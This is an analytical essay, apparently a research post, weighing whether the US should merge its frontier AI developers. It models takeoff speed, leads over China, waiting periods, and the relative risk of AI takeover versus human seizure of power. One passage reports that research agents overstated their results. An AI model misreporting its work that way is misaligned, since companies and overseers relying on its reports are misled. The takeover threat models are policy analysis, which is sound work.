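China begins nationalising its AI research in mid-2026, before the American merger, so the scenario does not test whether an American merger would provoke a Chinese one. The happy ending is also not evidence that mergers work. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote an ending in which the race continues, then added this one to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The scenario does show that merging and pausing are separate decisions. OpenBrain becomes safer because it stops using a dangerous model, and a government could order several companies to stop without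 merging them.

### Slowing down without merging

Armstrong and colleagues mention that the teams in their model could also escape the race by agreeing on more safety than each would choose alone. The leaders of two American companies proposed versions of such an agreement in November 2026.

#### A waiting period

Amodei proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working within the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so they could examine models that a company never releases.

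The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help develop the next. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It has also delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed waiting period in a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but neither wait would provide that much time.

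Four months is still within the range of what a merger might add. On the figures used above, removing domestic rivals gave the leader three extra months in AI 2027 and six in the example with a nine-month lead over China. The wait uses up some of the lead over China, while a merger lets the leader use more of it. But a law that made every American company wait would do much the same as removing the leader's domestic rivals, since none of them could overtake it during the wait. Such a law could provide most of the benefit of a longer pause without putting one project in charge.

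The wait also slows progress more in a fast takeoff, because it interrupts the feedback loop in which AI models help develop better ones. If people still did most of the research, a company could carry on almost normally while its new model waited to be used.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that all this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had first likened Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. His objection is strongest if alignment needs years of work, but in that case a merger that added six months would not be enough either.

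Congress may not pass the law in any form. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Without a law, a company that waits can fall behind one that doesn't, which is the problem a merger would solve.

#### Agreed limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman credit commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, so they want to keep several companies and have them agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), a short commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since a limit that moves only when safeguards improve could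 hold for a long time. But that depends on who decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and the proposal names no outside body to do it.

The companies would also need a shared measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. The logarithm of perplexity, for which lower is better, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

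Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that each company measures itself on its own code, so nobody can compare the scores. He also warned that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results, and that this might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both score about 0.904 on the measure, but on Anthropic's index of capability GPT-4o gets 127 and o1 gets 142.5. A company could therefore stay under the limit and still build a much more capable model.

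A merger would avoid part of this problem, because the merged project would not need to compare its score with those of domestic competitors or worry that they were cheating. The project would still need a way to tell when its models had become too dangerous to improve further, and it would have no competitor like Anthropic to point out flaws in its measure.

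## Measuring takeoff speed and the leads between developers

The argument about merging depends on how fast AI progresses once AI does AI research, and on how many months ahead the leading developer is. Nobody can measure that pace yet, because people still do much of the research. The closest substitutes are today's pace of progress, the research tasks AI can already do, and how much AI speeds up the people who use it. The lead is easier to observe, but outsiders can usually compare only the models that companies have released.

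### The current pace

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses their abilities as time horizons. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. Then it runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are. The model usually finishes them much sooner than a person would.

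In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original data had shown a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). Annual growth has therefore risen from three- or fourfold to about tenfold. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

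The doubling time matters more to the argument about merging than the horizon itself, because it determines how large a gap a given lead produces. It is also more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and rough estimates of task length. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks remains untested. If they did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower than it is. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates time horizons on a separate benchmark, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months up to February 2026.

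Multiplying the time horizon by ten can take a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. But the best models already had a horizon of about an hour by March 2025, so the easy stretch below 30 minutes cannot explain the rapid progress since then.

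A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble research. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The November update added some that require judgment, and models did worse on these. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what to research next is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

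### Research that AI can do alone

Companies have begun to measure how well AI does their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

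These figures are hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give the AI. If they give it harder tasks as it improves, the rise from 23% to 46% understates its progress. The 46% figure also overstates how much of their work it could do if they keep back the tasks they expect it to fail.

A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a time horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of the best figure on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger difference at 80% reliability. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the horizon implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as that implied by Google's.

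Naam thinks forecasts of imminent superintelligence are badly misleading for this reason. But 80% may be an unfair standard for real work. If more than a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible as described, no model could reach 80% at any task length. A constant difference between clean and messy tasks would only postpone automation. With horizons growing tenfold a year, a tenfold difference delays it by one year and a 33-fold difference by about 18 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the difference is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, research will speed up less than the benchmarks suggest.

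Inventing new methods is harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to improve on an existing way of training AI. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human invention that the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although they ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. Two newer models did better but still fell short, and they already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence about invention.

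A single method is a small sample, and a model could score badly because it missed one idea. Still, the takeoff models discussed earlier start from full automation, which includes finding such ideas. The agents also overstated their results, so a company relying on its agents' reports might believe its research was going faster than it was.

The best models do better on less inventive work. Epoch AI gave them 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, including planning research projects, and the top two models scored 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

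### How much AI has sped up research

AI can speed up research without doing it alone. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

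The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Outsiders can check little else. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the public version of an earlier Anthropic report said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

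If the overall pace has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Software is only one source of progress, so if nothing else has accelerated, it must be improving at two to three times its old speed to double the total. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, and the supply of computing power has not accelerated, research labour must rise by the square of the increase in software progress:

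**labour speed-up = (software speed-up)² = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times**

Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the required speed-up keeps rising. Cotra guesses the required speed-up is now about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

That agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) warned that a staff survey had given little evidence, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Randomised trals used to offer a better test, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that many developers now refuse to work without AI on tasks where they expect it to help most. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the speed-up from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents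 alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

### Why fast progress may not keep accelerating

A constant doubling time means a constant pace, however short the doubling time is. In an accelerating takeoff, the doubling time would keep shrinking. It has shrunk from seven months to 3.6 months, but that is a single change and could have a one-off cause.

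Progress could have sped up for reasons other than AI improving AI research, and the most likely is a change in how companies train models. Epoch AI looked at four measures of capability and found that three had accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Those three mostly measure programming and mathematics. Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Adopting it could have been enough to speed up progress in those fields.

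Anthropic's data are ambiguous too. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests that the data fit a sudden jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. METR argues against a jump alone, but if a jump was combined with a smaller acceleration, there would be less progress to attribute to AI's help with research.

A speed-up from AI will feed on itself only if r, the returns to software research, exceeds 1, so even a real speed-up does not show that it will. At Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, progress would be only about 16% faster after five doublings of software, which is too small a change to detect in data with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If r were 0.4, progress would slow to about a fifth of its initial pace over the same five doublings. Strongly diminishing returns should therefore show up much sooner than mildly increasing ones,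 at least after full automation. For now, the growing supply of chips could hide diminishing returns.

Cotra's calculation suggests that the feedback loop may already be contributing. If easy improvements are running out faster, AI has to help more and more just to hold the pace at twice its old level. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but weaker evidence against a later one, because a shortage of good research ideas might become a bottleneck only once AI had taken over most of the other work.

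The speedup from a software explosion also depends on the share of AI progress that comes from software. The calculations for a fast takeoff assumed about half. If the share were four-fifths, and AI made software progress eight times as fast on a fixed stock of chips, the overall pace would be 6.4 times normal instead of four times. A three-month lead would then produce a 40-fold gap in effective compute instead of a tenfold one. But without more chips for experiments, software progress might not stay that fast.

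### How far apart developers are

The leading American companies are close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 just behind them, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Index scores do not convert directly into months, but the ranking fits Cotra's observation that the three companies have stayed within a few months of one another.

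Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best of them match the top closed models of six or seven months earlier on cybersecurity. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag also roughly indicates how far China is behind. It is a little shorter than the nine months Mowshowitz accepts, but the lag in cybersecurity may differ from the lag in AI research.

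If both developers follow the same path, the gap in time horizon is:

**gap = 2^(lag / doubling time)**

The table compares the earlier and current trends with one that is twice as fast as today's.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.8 times | 15 times |
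| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times | 32 times |

At today's pace, if the leader's AI can complete 27-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, the AI of a developer three months behind can complete 15-hour tasks at the same rate, and that of a developer seven months behind can complete 7-hour tasks. These differences are commercially large but far from a decisive strategic advantage.

A three-month lead also produced a 1.8-fold gap in effective compute in the earlier calculations for a fast takeoff. The two gaps match only because effective compute and time horizons both happen to grow about tenfold a year. A model with twice the effective compute does not necessarily handle tasks twice as long.

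China's shortage of chips may matter more than how many months it lags behind. Suppose the leading American developer had ten times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that difference equals a year of progress.

The chip shortage would hurt Chinese developers more once AI did the research, because their chips would have to run both the AI researchers and the experiments. The shortage could also outlast any American lead in software.

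### What hides the true lead

Companies finish models before they release them, so a comparison of public models can be wrong by months. If two developers each compare their latest release, then:

**true lead = public lead + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release**

Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model three months before release and the other one month before. Their public lead is zero, but the true lead is two months. A company using its best model to speed up its own research might delay release further. The public lead could then shrink while the true lead grew, which would mislead a government that relied on release dates.

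METR found an acceleration of 1.9 times at Anthropic, but only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

A third possibility is that Anthropic has accelerated more than its rivals. If Anthropic and a rival had started at the same pace and now progressed at 1.9 and 1.4 times that pace, Anthropic's lead would grow by about four months a year. OpenAI shared first place in October, which suggests that this is not happening among public models, but the ranking does not cover unreleased ones.

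Lags between public models underestimate how far ahead a secretive leader could get, because followers may depend on the leader's releases. A developer can train its models on the answers of a leader's public model, which is called distillation. This makes its models more capable and can let them match many of the leader's scores, but the developer doesn't have to discover how the leader achieved them. If the leader stopped releasing its models, the follower would have to make the next advances itself, and a lag of seven months might become much longer.

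Theft has the opposite effect. A follower that stole the leader's weights could secretly have equally good AI, so even the leader would overestimate its lead. Ideas can leak as well as weights. Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, part of its lead consists of ideas a rival could use immediately.

Benchmarks may also hide a gap between models. Once two models answer nearly every question, their scores look alike even if one is much more capable. METR found that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its older tasks, so it needed longer tasks. Epoch AI has started reviewing the quality of benchmarks. Of the eight that Mantell and Stewart mention, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge four.

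### Observations that would favour each half

Evaluators have to measure the pace of progress and the time lag between developers together, because if the pace doubles and the lag halves, the capability gap stays the same. They would therefore learn the most from checking whether lags shrink as quickly as progress speeds up.

Recent history slightly supports the fast half. The pace of progress has roughly doubled, and the leading companies still seem to be a few months apart, as they were two years ago. But "a few months" is too vague to be strong evidence. If the lead had fallen from four months to two, the gap in capability would have stayed the same, and outsiders might easily have missed the change.

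The evidence for the fast half would be stronger if one company's progress kept accelerating without a matching increase in chips, while its rivals took as many months as before to reproduce its results. Models that could match human inventions they had never seen would also support it, because they would remove one of the clearest remaining obstacles to full automation. Evidence for the slow half would include a doubling time that settled at three or four months, or rivals that repeatedly matched secret advances within weeks. Very fast progress alone would not support the fast half, since every leading company might keep up.

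Evaluators could observe any of this directly only by testing unreleased models from several companies on the same tasks at about the same time. METR's assessment at Anthropic covered only that company and took eleven weeks. If AI research were running at ten times its normal pace, a company would make about two years of ordinary progress during an assessment of that length.

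## Deciding when takeoff speed is unknown

A government may have to decide whether to merge its AI developers before anyone knows how fast takeoff will be. In the invented example used earlier, a merger lowers the combined risk of catastrophe by 5 points in a fast takeoff and raises it by 10 points in a slow one. If p is the chance of a fast takeoff, the average result of merging is:

**expected gain = 5p − 10(1 − p) = 15p − 10**

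Merging does more good than harm in expectation only if p, the probability of a fast takeoff, is above two thirds. A merger does twice as much harm in a slow takeoff as it does good in a fast one, so a fast takeoff has to be more than twice as likely as a slow one.

Someone who thinks takeoff will probably be fast could therefore still have good reason to oppose a merger. At even odds of a fast takeoff, merging adds 2.5 points of risk on average. Few published estimates clearly pass the threshold. Davidson and his co-authors put the probability of a software explosion at about 20% to 60%, depending on how much acceleration counts as fast.

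The threshold is based on invented figures, so its exact value means little. Its sensitivity to those figures is more useful.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest of the example the same. The middle columns show how many points of risk a merger removes (+) or adds (−).

| Assumption | Change | Fast | Slow | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
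| Original example | None | +5 | −10 | Merge if a fast takeoff is more than 67% likely |
| A government could check the leader | Risk of seizure without a merger in a fast takeoff is 15%, not 25% | −5 | −10 | Do not merge |
| A slow takeoff concentrates power anyway | Risk of seizure without a merger in a slow takeoff is 15%, not 5% | +5 | 0 | Merge |
| China's response cancels the safety benefit | A merger changes neither risk in a fast takeoff | 0 | −10 | Do not merge |
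| Safeguards on the merged project work | Risk of seizure with a merger in a slow takeoff is 10%, not 17% | +5 | −3 | Merge if a fast takeoff is more than 38% likely |

In three of the four altered cases, takeoff speed no longer affects the decision. If the government could probably stop a company from seizing power, but nobody could stop a government-run project, a merger is harmful at both speeds. If one company would outgrow the others over a decade, which the RAND model suggests could happen between countries, a merger does no net harm in a slow takeoff and some good in a fast one.

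These two assumptions could both be true. A sudden takeoff might alarm officials into restraining the leader, but if one company grew only a little faster than its rivals every year, officials might never see an obvious moment to act. A merger would then add 5 points of risk in a fast takeoff and none in a slow one. Speed would matter again, but in the opposite direction from the original argument.

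The assumptions are also linked, so changing them one at a time can mislead. Davidson and Hadshar point out in their note for Forethought that either arrangement will go well only if the US government does its job well, whether it manages one project or regulates several. Suppose a competent government cut the risk of seizure in a fast takeoff to 15% without a merger and 20% with one, and left the slow-takeoff figures at 5% and 10%. A merger would gain 3 points in a fast takeoff and lose 3 in a slow one, so the threshold would be 50%. A competent government makes the choice matter less, because either mistake would do less harm.

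### How likely and how bad each catastrophe is

People who agree about all of this might still disagree about merging because they have different views of how dangerous misaligned AI is. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which they say is lower than many estimates, and they list this among the ways their opposition to a merger could be mistaken.

In the example, the threshold depends heavily on the figures for losing control to AI. Suppose that when people keep control of AI, a small group is as likely as before to seize power. If every figure for losing control falls to a third of its original value, so that the risk in a fast takeoff without a merger is 10%, the threshold rises from 67% to 89%. If the figures double from their original values instead, the threshold falls to 40%.

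This calculation assumes that a merger removes the same share of the danger however large that danger is. Someone who is nearly certain that current methods will fail may reject this assumption, since a few more months of safety work would then make little difference. The case for merging is therefore strongest for people who think the danger is large but that a little more time could often prevent it, and they may not be the most pessimistic.

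There is also a disagreement about values. The example counts a human seizure of power as exactly as bad as losing control to AI. If a seizure is w times as bad, a merger gains 8 − 3w points in a fast takeoff and 2 − 12w in a slow one, and the threshold becomes:

**break-even chance of a fast takeoff = (12w − 2) / (6 + 9w)**

| How bad a seizure is, compared with losing control to AI | When merging pays |
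|---|---|
| A tenth as bad | At either speed |
| Half as bad | Above 38% |
| Equally bad | Above 67% |
| Twice as bad | Above 92% |
| Three times as bad | At neither speed |

#### The case that a human takeover is worse

Davidson leans towards thinking that w is above 1. He argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that evolution and experience have often rewarded people for selfishness, while developers can watch an AI system closely in training and reward it for kindness. The relevant comparison is between the people and the AI systems that would actually seize power, both of which would be worse than average. A person who seizes power is more likely than most people to be callous or vengeful. An AI system that seized power would have escaped human control, but its developers might still have given it fairly good values.

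He sees weaknesses in this. Companies will probably train future models mostly on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, and such a model might use the future for something people would find worthless. Nobody knows much about the values of an AI system that would rebel, so the range of possible outcomes is very wide.

On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to cause human extinction. The commenter argued that almost no competent person wants everyone dead, and that most of what people want involves other people, even if they only want to be feared. A bad regime might also change while people are still alive. Another commenter replied that conquerors have always needed other people's help, so history does not show what someone would do without that need. This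 commenter added that a dictator might find AI companions more agreeable than human ones.

A third comment, which bears more directly on mergers, suggests comparing worlds in which people only just fail to solve alignment with worlds in which they only just succeed. A merger that adds a few months can make a difference only in such worlds. The AI takeovers it prevents would therefore tend to involve systems that had absorbed some human values, and those takeovers may be less terrible than a typical one. This raises the value of w to use when deciding on a merger, but only if near misses in alignment do produce milder takeovers.

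#### The case that concentrated control is the least bad option

Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, defends nearly the opposite view. Herd thinks that struggling for power corrupts people but holding it securely would improve them. Rulers have done much of their worst harm because they feared being overthrown, wanted scarce resources or had advisers who lied to them. A ruler with a loyal artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be safe, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could get an honest answer to any question. In Herd's view, most people in that position would come to want good things for others over decades or centuries.

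Herd estimates a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one person controls superintelligence, and a 1–10% chance of a horrible one. Giving advanced AI to most of the population seems more dangerous to him, since anyone could use it to design weapons or build still better AI. Defenders would have to counter every new weapon, or set up surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power that distributing AI was meant to prevent.

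If Herd is right, w might be as low as 0.1, and merging would be the better choice at either speed. But w is that low only if his horrible outcome is no worse than losing control to AI. He has in mind a sadist with unlimited power, which many people would consider far worse than extinction. If that outcome were ten times as bad as losing control and had a 10% chance, w would be back to 1.

A commenter under the post summed up its evidence as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter argued that people who hurt others for a small profit show how little they care about them, and that taking away the profit would not change this. Herd answered that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that this is enough once generosity requires no sacrifice. Nobody can test his answer, because no ruler has ever been that secure. It also contradicts Cotton-Barratt's view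 that people behave decently partly because society rewards and punishes them. Herd accepts that a ruler could order the AI to flatter them, although he thinks this is unlikely.

Even if secure power improves people, a merger might not provide that security. In a slow takeoff, the leaders of a merged project would spend years worrying about elections, courts, colleagues and China. Herd himself says this kind of contest makes people worse. His argument fits a very fast takeoff better, because the contest would be short.

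His main comparison, between one ruler and a world in which most people have dangerous AI, also differs from the one a government faces. The alternative to a merger is usually a handful of companies that limit what their customers can do. He thinks a few rivals would be unstable because the leader would sabotage the rest, but he also says that without the risk of misalignment he would be undecided between concentrating and spreading power. The example already counts that risk separately, so using his conclusion to lower w as well would count it twice.

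Herd does not recommend any of this as safe. He would prefer a pause, and he calls the whole subject "far too uncertain to bet the future on". He thinks a small group is better than one person, and a group under democratic direction is better still.

### Waiting for signs of acceleration

A government could wait until AI research is clearly accelerating before deciding whether to merge frontier developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem of when to act as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

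Suppose that signs of a fast takeoff appear in time in 60% of fast takeoffs, and that a late, hurried merger brings only half the usual benefit. Waiting then gains 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 points in a fast takeoff. Suppose also that one slow takeoff in ten looks fast for a while and triggers a needless merger, which costs 1 point on average. With the other figures from the original example, the choices compare as follows:

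| Chance of a fast takeoff | Merge now | Wait for signs | Never merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | −2.5 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 80% | +2 | +1 | 0 |

Waiting is the best choice when the chance of a fast takeoff is between 40% and 72%. The option to wait therefore slightly raises the threshold for merging immediately. The effect is small because the signs of takeoff speed in this example are unreliable and a late merger is much less useful.

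The signs could be even poorer, because an assessment as long as METR's at Anthropic would use up more than half of a four-month takeoff. The merger would also take time. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that a direct takeover of American companies would raise compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional questions that would be hard to resolve quickly. An emergency order might postpone some of these disputes, but the staff would still have to combine incompatible software and decide who was in charge.

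#### What would set off a late merger

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised something like a conditional merger. If a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Two years would leave time to organise a merger in almost any takeoff. But a trigger that early relies on a forecast, because nobody can observe the speed of a takeoff that has not begun. A trigger based on observed speed, however, may come only after the leader is far ahead. The charter's trigger also depended on when AGI was expected, not on how fast progress would be afterwards, so it could have set off a merger before a slow takeoff as easily as before a fast one.

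A promise of this kind also has to remain in force until it is needed. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found no mention of stepping aside in the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026. In that document, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) opposes letting AI consolidate power in a few hands, but expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This leaves room for a joint pause, but Altman doesn't specify what would trigger one or commit OpenAI to joining anyone.

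Governments may act on signs that have little to do with takeoff speed. The Cairo Review article lists four developments that could push the US government towards taking control: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on frontier AI, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Military dependence would probably be greatest after a slow takeoff, because the armed forces would have had years to adopt AI. A government that acted on these signs might therefore merge its developers when the original example gives the strongest reason not to.

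A merger may never happen. *Soft Nationalization*, an analysis of how the US government might control AI companies, says a single consolidated project is unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. It predicts that officials will tighten their control step by step as they worry more about national security. The Cairo Review article also predicts gradual escalation, starting with reporting rules, then government influence over releases, then classified work. Each step gives the state more power over the companies, so even without a merger they may be less independent than the slow-takeoff half of the argument assumes.

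#### Preparing without committing

A government could also take smaller steps that make a later merger easier. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) presents an economic model in which a firm adopting AI can deploy it fully, run a pilot or wait. Full deployment costs money that the firm cannot recover, and may leave it unable to benefit fully from better AI later. For a government, the equivalent of a pilot might be placing inspectors in several companies, drafting the emergency law and building secure data centres that either one project or several could use.

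If such preparation let the government catch 80% of fast takeoffs in time and keep three quarters of the benefit, waiting would gain 3 points in a fast takeoff instead of 1.5. Merging immediately would then be the best choice only if a fast takeoff were more than 82% likely.

The comparison with a company is limited because the economic model leaves out strategic competition. China might treat American preparations as a sign that a merger was coming and start its own. A finished plan would also be convenient for a president who wanted control of AI for other reasons. If having the plan ready raised the chance of a needless merger in a slow takeoff from 10% to 20%, waiting would again be better than never merging only if a fast takeoff was more than 40% likely.

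### Undoing a merger

An early merger would be less risky if the government could reverse it. Suppose that if takeoff turned out to be slow, there would be an even chance that the government would split up the project before it did lasting harm. The expected loss in a slow takeoff would then fall from 10 points to 5, and the threshold from 67% to 50%.

Splitting up an AI project might be technically easier than splitting up a railway, because every successor could receive a full copy of the models. Chips and staff would be harder to divide, but the main obstacle would be political. The people with the authority to break up the project would be giving up a source of power, and they could argue that China made a breakup too dangerous.

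A government that would willingly give up its project probably would not have abused it. The mergers most likely to end in a seizure of power are the ones that the people in charge would refuse to undo, so an even chance of reversing a merger removes much less than half of the loss.

Delay makes a reversal harder. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Hadshar, reports her concern that several dynamics reinforce one another. People who have lost their economic importance are less able to resist, and they may not notice that they should if they cannot tell what is happening. Voters who could easily reverse a merger in its second year might be unable to by its tenth. A law that ended the merger after two years unless the legislature renewed it would help, because doing nothing would break up the project, but legislators would still have to resist pressure to renew the merger.

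Keeping the companies separate is not fully reversible either. Davidson and Hadshar report the common argument that, because a single project is inevitable, it is better to push for a good version early. They agree that the conclusion would follow from the premise, but they do not think a single project is inevitable. If a government is very likely to merge its developers in a panic later, the likely alternative to a careful early merger is a careless late one. An opponent of merging therefore needs some reason to think that the government can avoid a panicked merger.

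### Whether a merger changes takeoff speed

So far p has been the same with and without a merger. But a merger could itself make takeoff faster or slower. If m is the chance of a fast takeoff after a merger, the total risks in the original example are:

**risk without a merger = 17 + 38p**

**risk with a merger = 27 + 23m**

If the chance of a fast takeoff is 50% without a merger, the total risk is 36%. A merger that leaves this chance unchanged raises the total risk to 38.5%, and one that increases the chance to 60% raises the risk to about 41%. Merging becomes the better choice if it lowers the chance of a fast takeoff below 39%, so a fairly small effect on takeoff speed can reverse the decision.

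Pooling chips would make research faster. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling a project's chips doubles its research input, because it can run twice as many AI researchers and experiments. With their λ of 0.6, software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), so a takeoff that would have lasted four months would last less than three. A merged project could also move chips from serving customers to research, since customers would have no domestic competitor to switch to.

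More chips would not change r, the returns to software research. In this model, pooling chips therefore makes a takeoff that was already going to be fast start sooner and take less time, but does not turn steady progress into an explosion.

But bureaucracy that slowed research by a third would roughly cancel the benefit of doubling the chips. The Cairo Review article warns that a nationalised Chinese developer might lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to computing power, and the same could happen in the United States. A merger meant to beat China would probably slow research less than one meant to make AI safe, because its managers would have orders to hurry.

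A merger might also make takeoff seem faster to everyone outside the project. Altman argues that society needs time to deal with each new level of AI before the next arrives. Without competitors, the merged project could wait much longer between releases, and the public would then see larger jumps in capability even if research had not sped up. Employers, courts and voters would have less time to adjust, and so lose some of the protection that a slow takeoff is supposed to give.

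A merger would help most if it ruled out a fast takeoff altogether. The total risk would then be 27%, which is lower than the risk without a merger if the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 26%. But if the government could slow the companies just as well while keeping them separate, the risk would be 17%.
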